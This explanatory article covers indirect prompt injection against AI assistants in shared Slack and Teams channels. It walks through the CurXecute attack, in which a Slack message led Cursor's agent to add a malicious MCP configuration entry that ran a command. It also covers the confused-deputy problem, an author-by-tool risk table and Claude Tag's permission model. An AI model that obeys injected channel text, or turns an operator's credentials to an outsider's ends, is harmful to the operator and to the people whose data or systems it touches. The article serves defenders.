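# How Untrusted Messages in Shared Chat Channels Trigger Privileged Actions by AI Assistants

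## How a message in a shared channel can trigger a privileged action

An AI assistant in a workplace chat service is a language model that its owners have connected to a chat channel and to tools for reading data or taking action. Such assistants now answer questions, summarise threads, file tickets and edit code in Slack, Microsoft Teams, Discord and Telegram. Most of them work in shared channels, where several people, and usually several bots, can post text that others read. The operator, the person who runs or uses the assistant, has often given it access to things that many others in the channel cannot access, such as a code repository or a private folder.

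This arrangement has a known weakness. Someone who lacks a permission posts a message, the assistant reads it while working for someone else, and the assistant then uses the operator's permission to carry out the request in the message. The outsider doesn't need to guess a password or break into an account. The result is a privileged action, meaning one that the assistant or operator is allowed to take but the author of the triggering text is not.

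### From a message to a tool call

A chat assistant combines a language model, which can only turn text into more text, with an ordinary program. The program listens to the chat service, prepares the model's input and acts on its output. Slack's developer documentation shows the whole process in sample code, and assistants on other chat services work in broadly the same way.

When someone mentions the assistant by name, Slack sends the assistant's program an event, a small structured record of the writer's account identifier, the text, the channel and the time. The program therefore starts with a reliable record of who wrote what. According to Slack's *The Events API*, the program then acknowledges receipt, uses its own logic to decide what to do, and does it. Slack sends only events that the app's permissions cover, and it flags channels that two separate workspaces share.

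Next the program gathers context, because a question about "what we decided" makes no sense without the surrounding conversation. In the sample app from Slack's tutorial *AI Assistant*, a request to summarise a channel makes the program fetch up to 50 recent messages. If the app does not yet belong to the channel, it joins and tries again. The program lists the messages, each preceded by its author's account identifier, puts the developer's standing instructions at the top, and sends everything to the model as a single string. Only ordinary words such as "System" and "User" separate the developer's instructions from everyone else's messages, and anybody in the channel can type those words.

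The example in Slack's more recent guide, *Developing an agent*, leaves out even the names. The program searches public and private channels for up to 20 matching messages, fetches up to 100 replies from the thread around the best match, and pastes in only the text of each reply as "relevant context". These are teaching samples, and a production system may well take more care. In them, Slack and the program both have the information about who wrote each message, but the text given to the model either omits it or includes it as ordinary text.

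The model's output is also text. It may be an answer for people to read or, if the developer has told the model which tools exist, a tool call. A tool call is a structured request that names a tool and the values to pass to it. Software then carries out the request, for example by running a search, editing a file or posting a message. The result is usually added to the model's input for another round, so one question can lead to a series of actions.

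The program that runs the model holds the credentials, not the model itself. Slack's tutorial has the developer store a bot token, an app token and a key for the model provider as environment variables, which are settings that a running program can read. When the model emits a tool call, the program attaches the stored credential and sends the request, and the service checks that the token is valid and carries out the request. The service can verify that the assistant is allowed to take the action, but it can't determine whose words led to the request.

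In security, a trust boundary is the point where text or requests pass from a party with fewer permissions to a component with more. One such boundary in a chat assistant is where the program adds other people's messages to the model's prompt. In Slack's summary sample, a two-line loop does this, and little can go wrong because the model can only write an answer. If a developer gives the same model a tool that edits files, that loop lets everyone who posts in the channel influence what happens to those files.

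### Indirect prompt injection

An attack along this path is an indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker places instructions in content that a model reads while working for someone else. The software developer Simon Willison coined the broader term "prompt injection" in 2022 to describe the mixing of trusted and untrusted text in one prompt. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) complains that many people now use it to mean jailbreaking, which is tricking a chatbot into saying something its maker doesn't want it to say. He adds that developers who confuse the two tend to dismiss prompt injection as an embarrassment for the model's vendor, when it puts their own users at risk.

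Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. They wrote that people had until then assumed the attacker would be the person typing the prompt. In their attack, the attacker has no access to the system but leaves text where a search engine or an email assistant will fetch it. That text then affects whether and how the model calls other programs. They demonstrated the attack on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion engines and test applications they had built on GPT-4, and compared processing such text to running a stranger's code.

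*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) gives a newer definition, in which an injection occurs when instructions in outside content gain influence over a system that their source has no legitimate authority to direct. The typical case involves a user with a legitimate task, an agent that works on it, and an outside source that the agent consults. These roles are easy to distinguish in a web search, but in a shared channel the same person can be both user and outside source. A colleague might ask the assistant a question, and an hour later the assistant might read that colleague's messages to write a summary for someone else. The program would therefore have to determine who is the user and who is an outsider separately for each request.

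A language model can follow text that nobody meant as an order because it cannot reliably rank instructions by where they came from. Following instructions in text is what makes these systems useful, as Willison points out, and everything the program gathers ends up in one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written in December 2025 by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this problem with SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form reaches a database as a command. A parameterised query prevents SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately, so the database engine can never treat the data as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next token from all the text so far. Developers can mark passages as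 data or train a model to give them less weight, and David C grants that this makes attacks harder but doubts that it will ever rule them out.

### The confused deputy

Programmers encountered a version of this problem long before language models. A confused deputy is a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it, because it cannot identify whose request it is serving. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gives the standard example, an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

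Tymshare kept a compiler in a system directory, and anyone who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a file in that directory, so Hardy and his colleagues gave it permission to write anywhere there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the destination for his debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write to that file, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

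Hardy found problems with each of the obvious fixes. The compiler could not refuse all files in other directories, because users had good reasons to name them. It could not carry a list of sensitive files either, because someone would have to change the compiler whenever the list grew. He concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who invoked it and its own licence, and had no way to specify which one it was using for a given file. Tymshare first added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy came to prefer capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and authorise the holder to write to it. If users had passed the compiler capabilities instead of file names, a user without a capability for the billing file could not have directed the compiler to it.

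A chat assistant resembles Hardy's compiler at the point where the damage occurred. It has its own authority, an outsider supplies some text, and the access check on the file or account passes because the assistant is authorised. Hardy also observed that the code that wrote the debugging output was correct until the company gave the compiler its licence. Similarly, an assistant that has summarised a channel without trouble for a year can become dangerous when its owner connects a tool with write access.

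The analogy is weaker when it comes to fixing the problem. Tymshare's user could supply only the name of the output file, and the compiler would treat whatever the user entered as a file name. An outsider's message to a model, however, can change which operations the model requests, what they act on, and their order. David C therefore describes models as "inherently confusable". He argues that programmers can fix a classical confused deputy, but can only make a model's failures rarer and limit the harm they cause, and that a language model may be a poor choice for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

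The two cases also differ in who makes the request. At Tymshare, the culprit ran the compiler himself, so a compiler that wrote debugging output strictly on its user's authority would have stopped him. In a chat channel, the culprit may be a third party, and the victim is then the person who ran the assistant. Limiting the assistant to that person's authority gives no protection, because that person holds the permission the attacker wants to use. Hardy's other idea, granting authority piece by piece for the task at hand, is better suited to this case, and some recent designs that separate data from instructions use a similar approach.

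### CurXecute

In August 2025 Aim Labs, the research arm of the company Aim Security, published an attack that shows each step from a Slack message to code running on someone's computer. It named the flaw CurXecute. The flaw was in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent that can read and change files on a developer's machine. The agent reads Slack through an MCP server rather than as a member of the channel. An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data to an assistant through the Model Context Protocol, a common connection standard. Cursor lists these servers in a configuration file, and an entry can contain the command that starts the server, so anyone who can add an entry can choose a command for the developer's machine to run.

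Abu (2025), in *When Public Prompts Turn Into Local Shells*, gives the sequence:

1. A developer adds a Slack MCP server to Cursor, so that the agent can read messages.
2. An attacker posts a crafted message in a public Slack channel.
3. The developer opens a new chat in Cursor and asks for a summary of recent Slack messages.
4. The agent fetches the messages, the attacker's among them. The injected text steers the model into proposing an "improvement" to the configuration file: a new server entry, with the attacker's command as its start command.
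5. Cursor writes the proposed edit to disk and immediately starts the new entry. The command runs with the developer's own rights.

The researchers' command only created an empty file, to prove that they could run commands. Abu argues that an attacker with the same access could steal data or plant ransomware.

Cursor presented the change as a suggestion that the developer could reject, but it saved the edit to disk before the developer could respond. It also started new entries without asking, so the command had already run. A request for approval protects someone only if the software waits for an answer before acting.

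MITRE's *Cursor Agent is vulnerable to prompt injection via MCP Special Files* (2025), the official vulnerability entry (CVE-2025-54135), describes a slightly different gap. According to the entry, Cursor asked for approval before changing an existing settings file of this type but not before creating one, so the attack worked where a project folder had no such file yet. Abu's account concerns the file in the developer's home directory. In both accounts, an outsider's text led to code running on the machine without anyone's consent.

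Aim Labs reported the flaw to Cursor on 7 July 2025, and Cursor's developers merged a patch the next day. According to The Hacker News (2025), the repaired version, 1.3, came out on 29 July. Aim Labs published its findings on 1 August, and the catalogue entry followed on 5 August. The entry and Tenable's *CVE-2025-54135, CVE-2025-54136* both list 1.3.9 as the first safe version, so 1.3.9 is the safer number to rely on. The entry rates the flaw's severity at 8.6 out of 10 on CVSS, the usual scale for such flaws. The US National Vulnerability Database assumed an easier attack by someone with no prior access and rated it 9.8, a score that *CVE-2025-54135* repeats. The lower score seems to fit the Slack route better, since the attacker there must at least be able to post in the workspace.

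All of this was a demonstration by researchers. French, in *Cursor flaw risks RCE from prompt injections on MCP server, researchers say*, calls it a proof of concept, Tenable says no one exploited the flaw before its disclosure, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed exploitation as "none" on 5 August. Abu does not mention how many attempts the attack took or which model the agent was running. The case shows that the path exists, but not how often it would work.

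Cursor's patch fixed the file flaw but not the prompt injection. Its advisory, quoted in SecurityWeek's *Several Vulnerabilities Patched in AI Code Editor Cursor*, treats the injection as a separate weakness that an attacker would have to combine with the file flaw. An agent that reads Slack messages can still follow instructions in them, and Abu expects the same pattern to recur in other products. Cursor more or less conceded this when another firm, Zenity Labs, reported a related attack through support tickets. Cursor's August 2025 reply, preserved in Willison's *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, said that MCP servers that connect to untrusted data are a "known issue" and that users should limit themselves to servers that access trusted content. That advice is hard to follow in a shared channel, which exists so that many people can write in it. Slack now offers its own MCP server,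 and its *AI-assisted development* points developers to instructions for connecting it to Cursor.

### The conditions for the failure, and the "lethal trifecta"

A message in a shared channel can trigger a privileged action only under two conditions. An outsider's text must reach the model, and the model, or the person who reads its output, must have a permission that the outsider lacks. An outsider gains nothing from an agent that can do only what the outsider could already do. Even when both conditions hold, the action happens only if the model follows the text, which no model does every time, and the surrounding program allows the call.

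The second condition includes the reader because an assistant without tools can still do harm through its answers. The sample in Slack's agent guide has the model produce a list of "next actions", which the program posts for people to read. In the 2024 Slack AI case, the attack relied on a person to act on the assistant's reply.

A better-known test is Willison's "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. An attacker can steal data through an agent that has all three. The trifecta is a special case of the two conditions above, where the private data is something the outsider has no permission to read and the untrusted content is the outsider's text. Theft also requires a route for exfiltration, the transfer of data to the attacker. Shared channels tend to supply that route, since an attacker who can read the channel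 can read whatever the assistant posts there.

The trifecta has held up well as an explanation of data theft. Willison was still adding cases in July 2026, when Ayush Paul got Anthropic's Claude to disclose a user's name, home city and employer by having it follow a trail of links on a site he had prepared. Anthropic has since closed that route. Vendors have mostly responded like this, by blocking the assistant's means of sending data out, which Willison considers generally the easiest of the three conditions to remove.

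Blocking outgoing data does much less to prevent harm other than theft. The command in the CurXecute demonstration created a file on the developer's own machine, and no data had to leave it. Nor would data have to leave for a command to delete the developer's project, or for a tool call to merge faulty code, cancel an order or change who may enter a channel. Tymshare lost its billing records without anybody receiving a copy. An owner who has blocked every outgoing route still has to know, for each tool that changes something, whose text can reach the model that uses it.

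## Listing who can write to the assistant and what it can do

The first job for anyone who deploys or reviews a chat assistant is to find every way an outsider's text could trigger an action the outsider isn't permitted to take. A table is enough for this, with a row for each class of author whose text can reach the model and a column for each tool the assistant can use. For each cell, the owner checks whether the author could perform the tool's action today with their own account, without the assistant. If not, the owner marks the cell as a possible privileged action.

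### The table for an invented deployment

All worked examples from here on use one invented deployment. A company that sells through its own website runs an assistant in a Slack channel where employees discuss faults in the ordering software. A supplier's staff take part as guests, who are outsiders with access to only certain channels. Software posts error reports, support tickets, comments on code and calendar invitations in the channel, and people share links and upload files. The assistant can search public channels, propose a code change for someone else to review, post a message, query customer records and deploy new software to the live website.

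An X in a cell means the author lacks that right. In this invented company, employees hold the first three rights themselves, while guests may only post. The assistant's account can also query customer records and deploy, which none of the eight classes of author can do directly.

| Whose text can reach the model | Search public channels | Open a code change | Post a message | Query customer records | Deploy |
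|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | allowed | allowed | allowed | X | X |
| Supplier guests | X | X | allowed | X | X |
| People who can trigger an error report | X | X | X | X | X |
| People who can open a support ticket | X | X | X | X | X |
| People who can comment on code | X | X | X | X | X |
| People who can send a calendar invitation | X | X | X | X | X |
| Owners of linked pages | X | X | X | X | X |
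| Authors of uploaded files | X | X | X | X | X |

Of the 40 cells, 4 are permitted and 36 are marked. If the company removes the last two tools, 16 cells disappear, all of them marked because nobody in the table held those rights. Of the 24 cells that remain, 20 are marked. The assistant keeps every function that employees could already perform themselves.

The count is useful for comparing set-ups, but it does not measure risk. A deployment triggered by a support ticket could take the website down, while a search triggered by the same ticket may do no harm. An owner should look first at the columns for actions that change something or expose private data.

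Text is assigned to a row by who wrote it, regardless of who posted it. If an employee of the invented company uploads a customer's spreadsheet, its text belongs in the last row, even though the employee is trusted. The marks in the employees' row show a slightly different problem. An employee can ask for a customer's record without any hidden instruction, and whether the assistant should comply depends on whose account it acts under.

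### Filling in the columns

Each column should name one action, because a connected product often allows several. A connection to a code host may let the assistant read files, propose a change and merge it, and different people have permission to do each.

Claude Tag, Anthropic's current assistant for Slack channels, has some tools before anyone connects anything. According to Anthropic, every session can read its thread and the channel's history, search the workspace, and run code in a temporary cloud machine. Administrators can then add connections for the whole organisation, one workspace or one channel, and a channel normally inherits those set at the wider levels. An owner who checks only the channel's own settings will therefore miss some of what the assistant can access. Anthropic suggests asking Claude in the channel what it can access. This is quick, but the administrator's settings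 are a better record because Claude's answer is model output.

The columns also change over time. A connector that an administrator adds to Claude Tag works immediately in threads that are already running, so messages people posted last week can reach a tool that wasn't available when they wrote them. The tools available to GitHub's coding agent vary by repository, because it can use any MCP servers configured for the one it is working in, according to GitHub's *Integrating Copilot cloud agent with Slack*. In Cursor's Slack integration, according to Cursor's *Slack*, anyone on the company's Cursor team can change a channel's default repository, though the assistant announces the change in the channel.

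### Authors who are not members of the channel

The member list of the invented channel would show employees, supplier guests and a few bots, but not the other six classes of author. A bot counts as one member, but its posts can contain text from anyone who can fill in a web form, open a ticket or comment on code. A stranger needs only an employee's address to send a calendar invitation. The owner of a linked page may not know the channel exists.

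PromptArmor's *Securing Microsoft Copilot Cowork* (2026) gives a similar list for a real product, a Microsoft 365 assistant that can send email, post in Teams and edit files. The list includes email, chat from guests and other external people, documents with their comments and hidden text, plugin responses, web pages and meeting invitations. PromptArmor sells protection against this kind of attack and so has reason to make the list long, but each entry corresponds to a product function, and an owner can check which are switched on.

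Restricting who may message the assistant still leaves everyone whose content it reads on this list. The OpenClaw project, whose open-source assistant people reach through chat apps, tells users that injection remains possible even if they alone can message the bot, because web pages, emails, attachments and pasted logs can all carry instructions.

Any tool that reads text also adds to the list of who can write to the assistant. Searching public channels is a column in the table because it is something the assistant can do, but the search results contain text from everyone who posts in any public channel. If the invented company moved its error reports to a separate public channel, a search could still return them, so their row would have to stay in the table.

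An assistant with shared memory can also take in text that people wrote in a different channel weeks earlier. Claude Tag keeps notes for each channel, plus workspace notes that it saves from public channels and reads everywhere in the workspace. Pluto Security, a security company, tested the public beta by having Claude save a harmless made-up fact in one public channel. A different user, who had never belonged to that channel, later got the fact back word for word in another. A fact saved from a private channel did not appear in a public one.

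### How much of the conversation current products read

According to Slack's help page on the earlier Claude app, Claude could read the 20 most recent messages when someone mentioned it in a channel, or the 50 most recent replies in a thread. For coding tasks, Anthropic says it gathered context from all messages in a thread. In the same documentation, Anthropic warned that "Claude may follow directions from other messages in the context" and advised people to use it only in conversations they trust.

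Limiting the assistant to the last 20 messages in a channel restricts how long it can see a message, but not who can write one. In a busy channel, an attacker's post may drop out of those 20 within minutes, while in a quiet one it can stay there for days.

Both rules describe products that are being phased out. According to Slack's page, Claude Tag replaces the earlier app from 3 August 2026. The coding version still serves individual subscribers in workspaces that no organisation has connected to Claude Tag, but Anthropic retired the old bot in connected workspaces on 5 October 2026. An owner who still uses the figures of 20 and 50 should replace them.

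The new rules are broader in some ways and stricter in others. When someone mentions Claude partway through a thread, Claude receives the first message and a window of the replies, excluding replies from other bots. It still sees a bot's error report if that report starts the thread, as error reports often do. Claude also reads top-level messages in the channel until about 100 have arrived since it last posted there, and it can search public channels it has never joined.

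Claude Tag can also start work without a mention. It may answer a member's message when it judges that a reply would help, unless someone in the channel has switched this off. A guest's message outside the threads Claude has joined reaches it only as context unless the message mentions Claude. If an organisation restricts who may use Claude, an excluded member's replies reach the model with a label, and Anthropic states that Claude reads them but does not act on them. Such labels are better than a general warning, but they still depend on the model to follow them.

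Evidence conflicts on whether bots can trigger the assistant. Pluto Security found that Claude Tag ignored messages that software posted through Slack's API. According to Anthropic's current documentation, Claude can reply to a post by an app, bot or workflow if the post mentions it, except in channels shared with another company. The behaviour may have changed since the test. An owner can check by having a harmless bot mention the assistant.

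The next table compares Claude Tag with five other products. It draws on the GitHub and Cursor pages above, OpenAI's *Using @ChatGPT in Slack and Microsoft Teams*, Slack's help pages for its Slackbot assistant, and Microsoft's help pages for Copilot in Teams group chats. Copilot in group chats was still in preview.

| Assistant | Text it can read | Who can start it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Tag | Part of the thread, channel messages, public channels through search | By default, anyone in a channel it has joined, if no guests are present |
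| GitHub Copilot in Slack | The entire thread | People with write access to every repository involved; no guests |
| Cursor in Slack | The entire thread and shared files | People who have linked a Cursor account |
| @ChatGPT | The conversation context available to it and connected company tools | People in enabled channels; no Slack guests |
| Slackbot | Everything in Slack that the person asking can view, connected apps, the web | All members by default |
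| Copilot in Teams group chats | Documents, chats and channels open to the person asking, and the web if enabled | People with a Copilot licence |

Most of these products control who can start the assistant more tightly than whose text it reads. GitHub states that only people with write access can have Copilot make changes or steer its work, but any participant in the conversation can provide input, and Copilot uses all the messages. The middle column determines the rows of the author-by-tool table. Slackbot and Copilot in Teams have the longest author lists of the six because an employee can usually view text from many people.

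### Reading the request, the thread, the channel or the workspace

The fewest people can write to an assistant that reads only the request, but such an assistant misses the context in earlier messages. A bug report on Cursor's forum, *Slack channel context isn't passed to the Cursor background agent*, gives an example. A user wrote in a test channel that the home icon in the navigation bar should have the primary colour, then mentioned Cursor in a second message and told it to make the change. The agent apparently received only the second message and found something unrelated to fix. People in a chat rarely repeat what a colleague has just said, but they would have to include it in any request to such an assistant that depends on it.

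Suppose the invented assistant accepted requests only from employees and read only the request and any links or files in it. The search tool would also have to be removed, because its results contain other people's text. The table would then have three rows, for employees, owners of linked pages and people who wrote uploaded files. With code changes and posts as the only remaining tools, it would have six cells, four of them marked. The table would no longer be complete if an employee pasted an error report into a request, because the report could contain text from someone outside those three groups.

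Reading the whole thread restores most of the assistant's usefulness, because a thread usually deals with one subject, but it also adds everyone who posted in the thread to the list of authors. In the invented channel, an employee might well ask for help underneath an error report, which would add the person who triggered the report to that list. Long threads also bring in old text. Copilot in Teams covers the past 30 days of a thread by default, according to Microsoft.

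An assistant that reads the whole channel can connect remarks that nobody addressed to it. Anthropic's *Claude Tag now reads even more of the room* (2026) gives the example of two engineers, one with a theory about a bug and the other with the evidence for it. Neither asks for anything, but Claude opens a thread and starts to investigate. Anthropic claims that the wider view made Claude roughly 30% better at judging when to respond. It mentions a grading rubric but gives no sample size, and the figure measures the timing of replies, so it is little evidence of whether the answers improved. The drawback is that everyone who can get text into the channel, including bots, may now influence whether the assistant starts work as well as what it does.

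Searching the workspace helps most when the answer lies in a channel the person asking has forgotten or never knew about. It also makes it hardest to list who can write to the assistant, because an attacker who can post in any public channel needs only to use words that a colleague is likely to search for. Claude Tag lets an organisation restrict search to channels that Claude has joined. Anthropic warns that answers may then miss context and says most organisations can leave the wider setting on. That seems reasonable for an assistant that only answers questions, but the narrower setting is a better start for one that can deploy software or change records, and the owner can widen it if people complain. Developers who build their own Slack assistant also choose, when they request permissions, whether file search covers only public channels or private ones too.

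As a compromise, the assistant can read the thread but follow instructions only from the person who called it. In *Use the Customer.io agent in Slack*, the marketing software company Customer.io says its assistant works this way, using other people's messages as reference and treating them as untrusted. This keeps nearly all of the assistant's usefulness. But the model still receives the untrusted text, so the rows should stay in the table unless software outside the model enforces the rule.

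### Guests and channels shared between companies

Guests appear on the member list like colleagues but have far fewer rights, so most of their row is still marked. Slack Connect, which lets companies share a channel, adds people whom the assistant's owner neither hired nor invited individually. According to Slack, the other company's people can be allowed to add files, apps, workflows, and more people from organisations already in the channel. Each new app is another bot whose posts may contain text written by strangers.

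The strictest approach is to have the assistant refuse to answer while outsiders are present. Microsoft's channel agent for Teams does this in channels that include guests or members from other companies. *The Channel Agent Brings AI Interactions to Teams Channels* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2026) calls this limitation "a real deal breaker" because the organisations most likely to pay for Copilot also usually have guest accounts. OpenAI's restrictions are narrower. @ChatGPT doesn't respond to Slack guests, and OpenAI doesn't support it in Slack Connect channels. But in an ordinary channel with guests, OpenAI's rule only limits who gets a reply, so an employee who asks about the discussion may still expose the assistant to the guests' messages.

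Claude Tag is off by default wherever guests or another company are present, so it would not answer in the invented deployment. Administrators can choose the "Channel only" setting, which removes the connections, repositories, instructions and memory that the channel would otherwise inherit and prevents Claude from searching the workspace. Claude keeps whatever an administrator attached directly to the channel, and guests can ask Claude to use it. Guests cannot approve a tool request, but they can have Claude change the channel's notes.

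These defaults have already changed once. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Control when Claude Tag responds* described Claude as always off in Slack Connect channels. Under the current rules, an administrator can turn Claude on there with channel-only access, and a scope that already allowed Claude in channels with guests now allows it in Slack Connect channels too. An owner who filled in the table in July and left out people from the other company would need to recheck the Slack Connect setting.

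The row also stays after a guest is removed. Once the last guest has left, new conversations in the channel return to their usual, wider access. The guest's old messages are still in the channel's history, and any notes the guest had Claude write are still in its memory, so both can reach a model that now has more tools than it had when the guest was there.

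## Checking who sent a message and whose permissions apply

A table of authors and tools shows an owner what could go wrong, but each time a message arrives, the assistant's program must determine who may invoke the assistant, whose text may enter its context, and whose permissions an action uses. Products often have one access setting that controls only who may invoke the assistant, and an owner can easily assume it covers the rest.

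With Claude Tag, people can by default invoke Claude in a channel without a Claude account, according to Anthropic's *Restrict where Claude Tag operates*. An administrator can limit this to people with an account in the organisation or, on the Enterprise plan, to people whose role includes the right to use Claude. In July 2026, when someone excluded by this setting replied in a thread, Claude learned that a message had arrived but did not receive its text. Anthropic has since replaced this rule, and Claude now receives such replies with labels. The change probably improves Claude's answers, since half a conversation is hard to follow, but it removes a limit that software enforced.

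The setting has other gaps. Every built-in role includes the right to use Claude, so an administrator who wants to exclude colleagues with Claude accounts must first move them to a custom role. According to Anthropic, the setting covers only messages that people send themselves, so an excluded member might still get a request through by filling in a form whose answers a bot posts with a mention of Claude. An owner also cannot list who may invoke Claude in a single channel. The setting does not affect permissions either, because everyone who may invoke Claude in a channel can use the same connections.

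### Acting as the requester, as the assistant or through a shared account

An assistant that acts as the requester uses the credentials of whoever asked. Slack's GitHub app works this way, according to Tenable's *Understanding Claude Tag's access model in Slack* (2026). Someone who runs its command in a channel sees only what their own GitHub account can see, so a member with few rights gains no extra access by asking. The connected service logs the action under the requester's name, even when an injection caused it and the requester didn't want it.

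An assistant can instead have its own dedicated account in each service. Everyone who can invoke the assistant can then use whatever that account can reach, including people who otherwise have no such access. The owner can keep the account's permissions narrow and revoke them all at once. The service's log records the assistant's actions but not who requested them.

An assistant on a shared service account uses the same login as other programs or people. A channel member may then get access through the assistant that the account has only because another program needs it, and the log doesn't show which actions were the assistant's. The worst case is an assistant that uses an administrator's personal login, which gives the whole channel the administrator's access and records the assistant's actions under the administrator's name.

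| Account used | What a member with few rights can get by asking | What the connected service's log shows |
|---|---|---|
| The requester's | Only what the member could already get | The requester's name, even if another person's text caused the action |
| The assistant's own | Anything the assistant's account can reach | The assistant, but not who asked |
| A shared service account | Anything the account can reach, including access meant for other programs | The account, but not which program or person used it |

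Acting with the requester's permissions mainly protects against people who openly ask for something they aren't allowed to have, although it looks like the safest option in this table. If the invented assistant acted as whoever asked, its tools for querying customer records and deploying would fail for employees, who can do neither. Employees can open a code change, though, so a support ticket that the assistant reads while working for one of them could still trigger a code change.

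Having the assistant act with the requester's permissions also fits poorly with group work. Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* (2026) gives two reasons for rejecting this approach as the basis for channels. Agents now run scheduled jobs long after the requester has logged off, and when three engineers and a product manager steer the same task, no one person's permissions are always the right ones. Also, if the assistant uses the requester's permissions to read a private document and then posts a summary, everyone in the channel can read the summary.

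Under the most restrictive arrangement, the assistant acts only if both its own settings and the requester's permissions allow the action. In June 2026 Anthropic said it planned to add this to Claude Tag for organisations with complicated clearances, along with one-off approvals for sensitive actions. The check would stop members from using Claude to open repositories they can't open themselves, but it would offer little protection against injected text in a request from someone who has access.

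### How Claude Tag handles permissions

In channels, Claude normally acts under its own accounts. It posts as the Claude app, opens pull requests as the Claude GitHub App, and uses accounts that an administrator supplies for other services. Claude has a separate identity in each private channel and a single identity across a workspace's public channels. Anthropic acknowledges that a member without access to a repository can ask Claude to read it if the channel's settings grant Claude that access. It calls this unusual but considers it necessary for agents that work with whole teams.

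Channel membership therefore becomes a form of access control. Tenable quotes a warning from Anthropic's documentation that connections attached to a public channel are available to anyone who joins, and in most workspaces anyone can. Anthropic suggests that administrators set a channel's access to suit its least-privileged member, which would prevent members from exceeding their own permissions by asking Claude openly. However, the same article says that the teams that get the most from Claude grant it generous access from the start. An administrator can't follow both suggestions in a channel whose members have different permissions, and limiting access to suit the least-privileged member is safer for any tool that can make changes.

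Anthropic's *How agent identity works* explains that Claude works in a temporary cloud machine that holds no credentials. A proxy between that machine and the outside checks each request against the administrator's rules and adds the credential only as the request leaves. This protects the credentials well, because injected text can't make Claude reveal a credential it has never received. But the text may still make Claude send a request to which the proxy adds the credential.

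Each account behind these connections needs checking. Tenable reports that for services such as Google Drive, Claude Tag reuses the login of the administrator who made the connection. An administrator who approves the connection while signed in to a personal account therefore creates the shared login described above. In its *Per-service connection guides*, Anthropic tells administrators to always connect a dedicated account for Claude. Tenable sells security products and describes itself as a partner of Anthropic, but an owner can check its claim by looking at which account appears in the service's log.

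Pluto Security, which sells a security product for workplaces, tested several of these limits in its own workspace in mid-2026. When someone outside a private channel asked Claude from another channel to summarise it, Claude replied that it couldn't find the channel. A member of the private channel who asked from elsewhere also got nothing, even after supplying the channel's identifier. When a member asked inside the channel, Claude read it normally. This favourable result deserves some weight because a security vendor has no obvious reason to make a product look safer than it is. But the result covers Slack's private channels, not the outside services whose accounts everyone in a channel shares.

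Pluto also found that Claude refused to work in a direct message until the tester had connected a personal Claude account. Anthropic has since relaxed this requirement. If the organisation leaves the access setting open, a full workspace member without a Claude account can now use Claude in a direct message for seven days, within a spending limit. Claude then acts under its own identity and can reach whatever it could reach in a new channel that member created. Every such member can therefore use Claude to reach anything an administrator connects for the whole workspace, in a conversation that no colleague can see.

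#### Personal connections in a channel

Claude can now also act as the requester in a channel. The page *Claude Tag*, on a personal website, dates this change to 24 September 2026. A personal connector is a tool, such as a calendar, that someone has added to their own Claude account. When a request needs one, Claude asks the requester in a prompt that only they can see. It then works with that person's permissions and records its actions under their name. If a colleague makes a request in the same thread, Claude uses the channel's connections or offers to use the colleague's own.

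The requester can choose to review every result before Claude posts it, or let Claude post directly unless an automatic check finds sensitive content. Anthropic warns that this check can miss sensitive content and does not consider whether others in the channel are allowed to see the material. The review covers what Claude posts in the channel, not each change it makes in the connected tool. Requesters can save their choice for future tasks so that the prompt no longer appears. On the Enterprise plan, an administrator can require review of every result, but no plan has a setting that turns off personal connectors in channels.

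Anthropic says that other people's messages reach Claude as information about the task, and that their senders can't use the requester's connectors. It is more cautious in saying that Claude "is designed" to take direction from the requester and not to let a colleague's message redirect the work. If a message did redirect the work, Claude would still have the requester's permissions. Pluto ran its tests before this feature existed in channels, so they don't show whether this can happen.

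Pluto tested injected text in channels where Claude acted under its own accounts. It hid harmless instructions in Slack messages, GitHub issues and project documents, and Claude refused every one that called for an unwanted action. When Claude fetches channel history, the tool adds a notice that the content is untrusted and that Claude should treat it as data. Pluto used a small set of attacks and expects someone will eventually find one that works.

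#### Scheduled work

A routine is a job that Claude runs on a schedule. Pluto found that any member of a channel could create one with a single sentence, without approval, and that it ran with the channel's connections. The routine keeps running if its creator leaves the organisation and stops only if someone removes the creator from the channel. A member with few rights can therefore use the channel's access repeatedly, not just for one answer. However, Claude refused to create a routine when the instruction came from a ticket that Pluto had asked it to summarise.

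### Finding out who caused an action

After a harmful action, an owner needs to know who asked for it and whose text led to it. Anthropic says Claude Tag has no single log of every task and who asked for it, so an investigator has to start with the connected service's own log, which shows Claude's account and usually the time. On GitHub, commits and pull requests link back to the Slack thread where the work began. For other services, the investigator may have to match times by hand.

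Claude Tag's export of network events is less complete than Anthropic's early description suggested. In June, Anthropic wrote that Claude Tag recorded every network call made with the agent's credentials. Pluto then had Claude create a GitHub issue and did not find it in the export, which at the time left out Git and MCP traffic. For recorded events that came from a person's request, the export named the Slack user and linked to the thread. Anthropic now calls the export "best effort" and warns that a missing entry doesn't prove that Claude made no request.

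Organisations on the Enterprise plan can also retrieve session transcripts through a separate interface, if they have enabled it. The transcripts contain the prompts, Claude's responses, its tool calls and the results of those calls. They are the best place to look for an injection, because an investigator who has only the requester's name can't tell what Claude read in a ticket or message before it acted.

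### Sender checks that failed in OpenClaw

OpenClaw connects a model to chat services through a program called a gateway. Its owner can set a sender allowlist, a list of accounts whose messages the assistant may accept. Four security advisories from 2026 describe ways to bypass such checks, and developers of other chat assistants could make the same mistakes.

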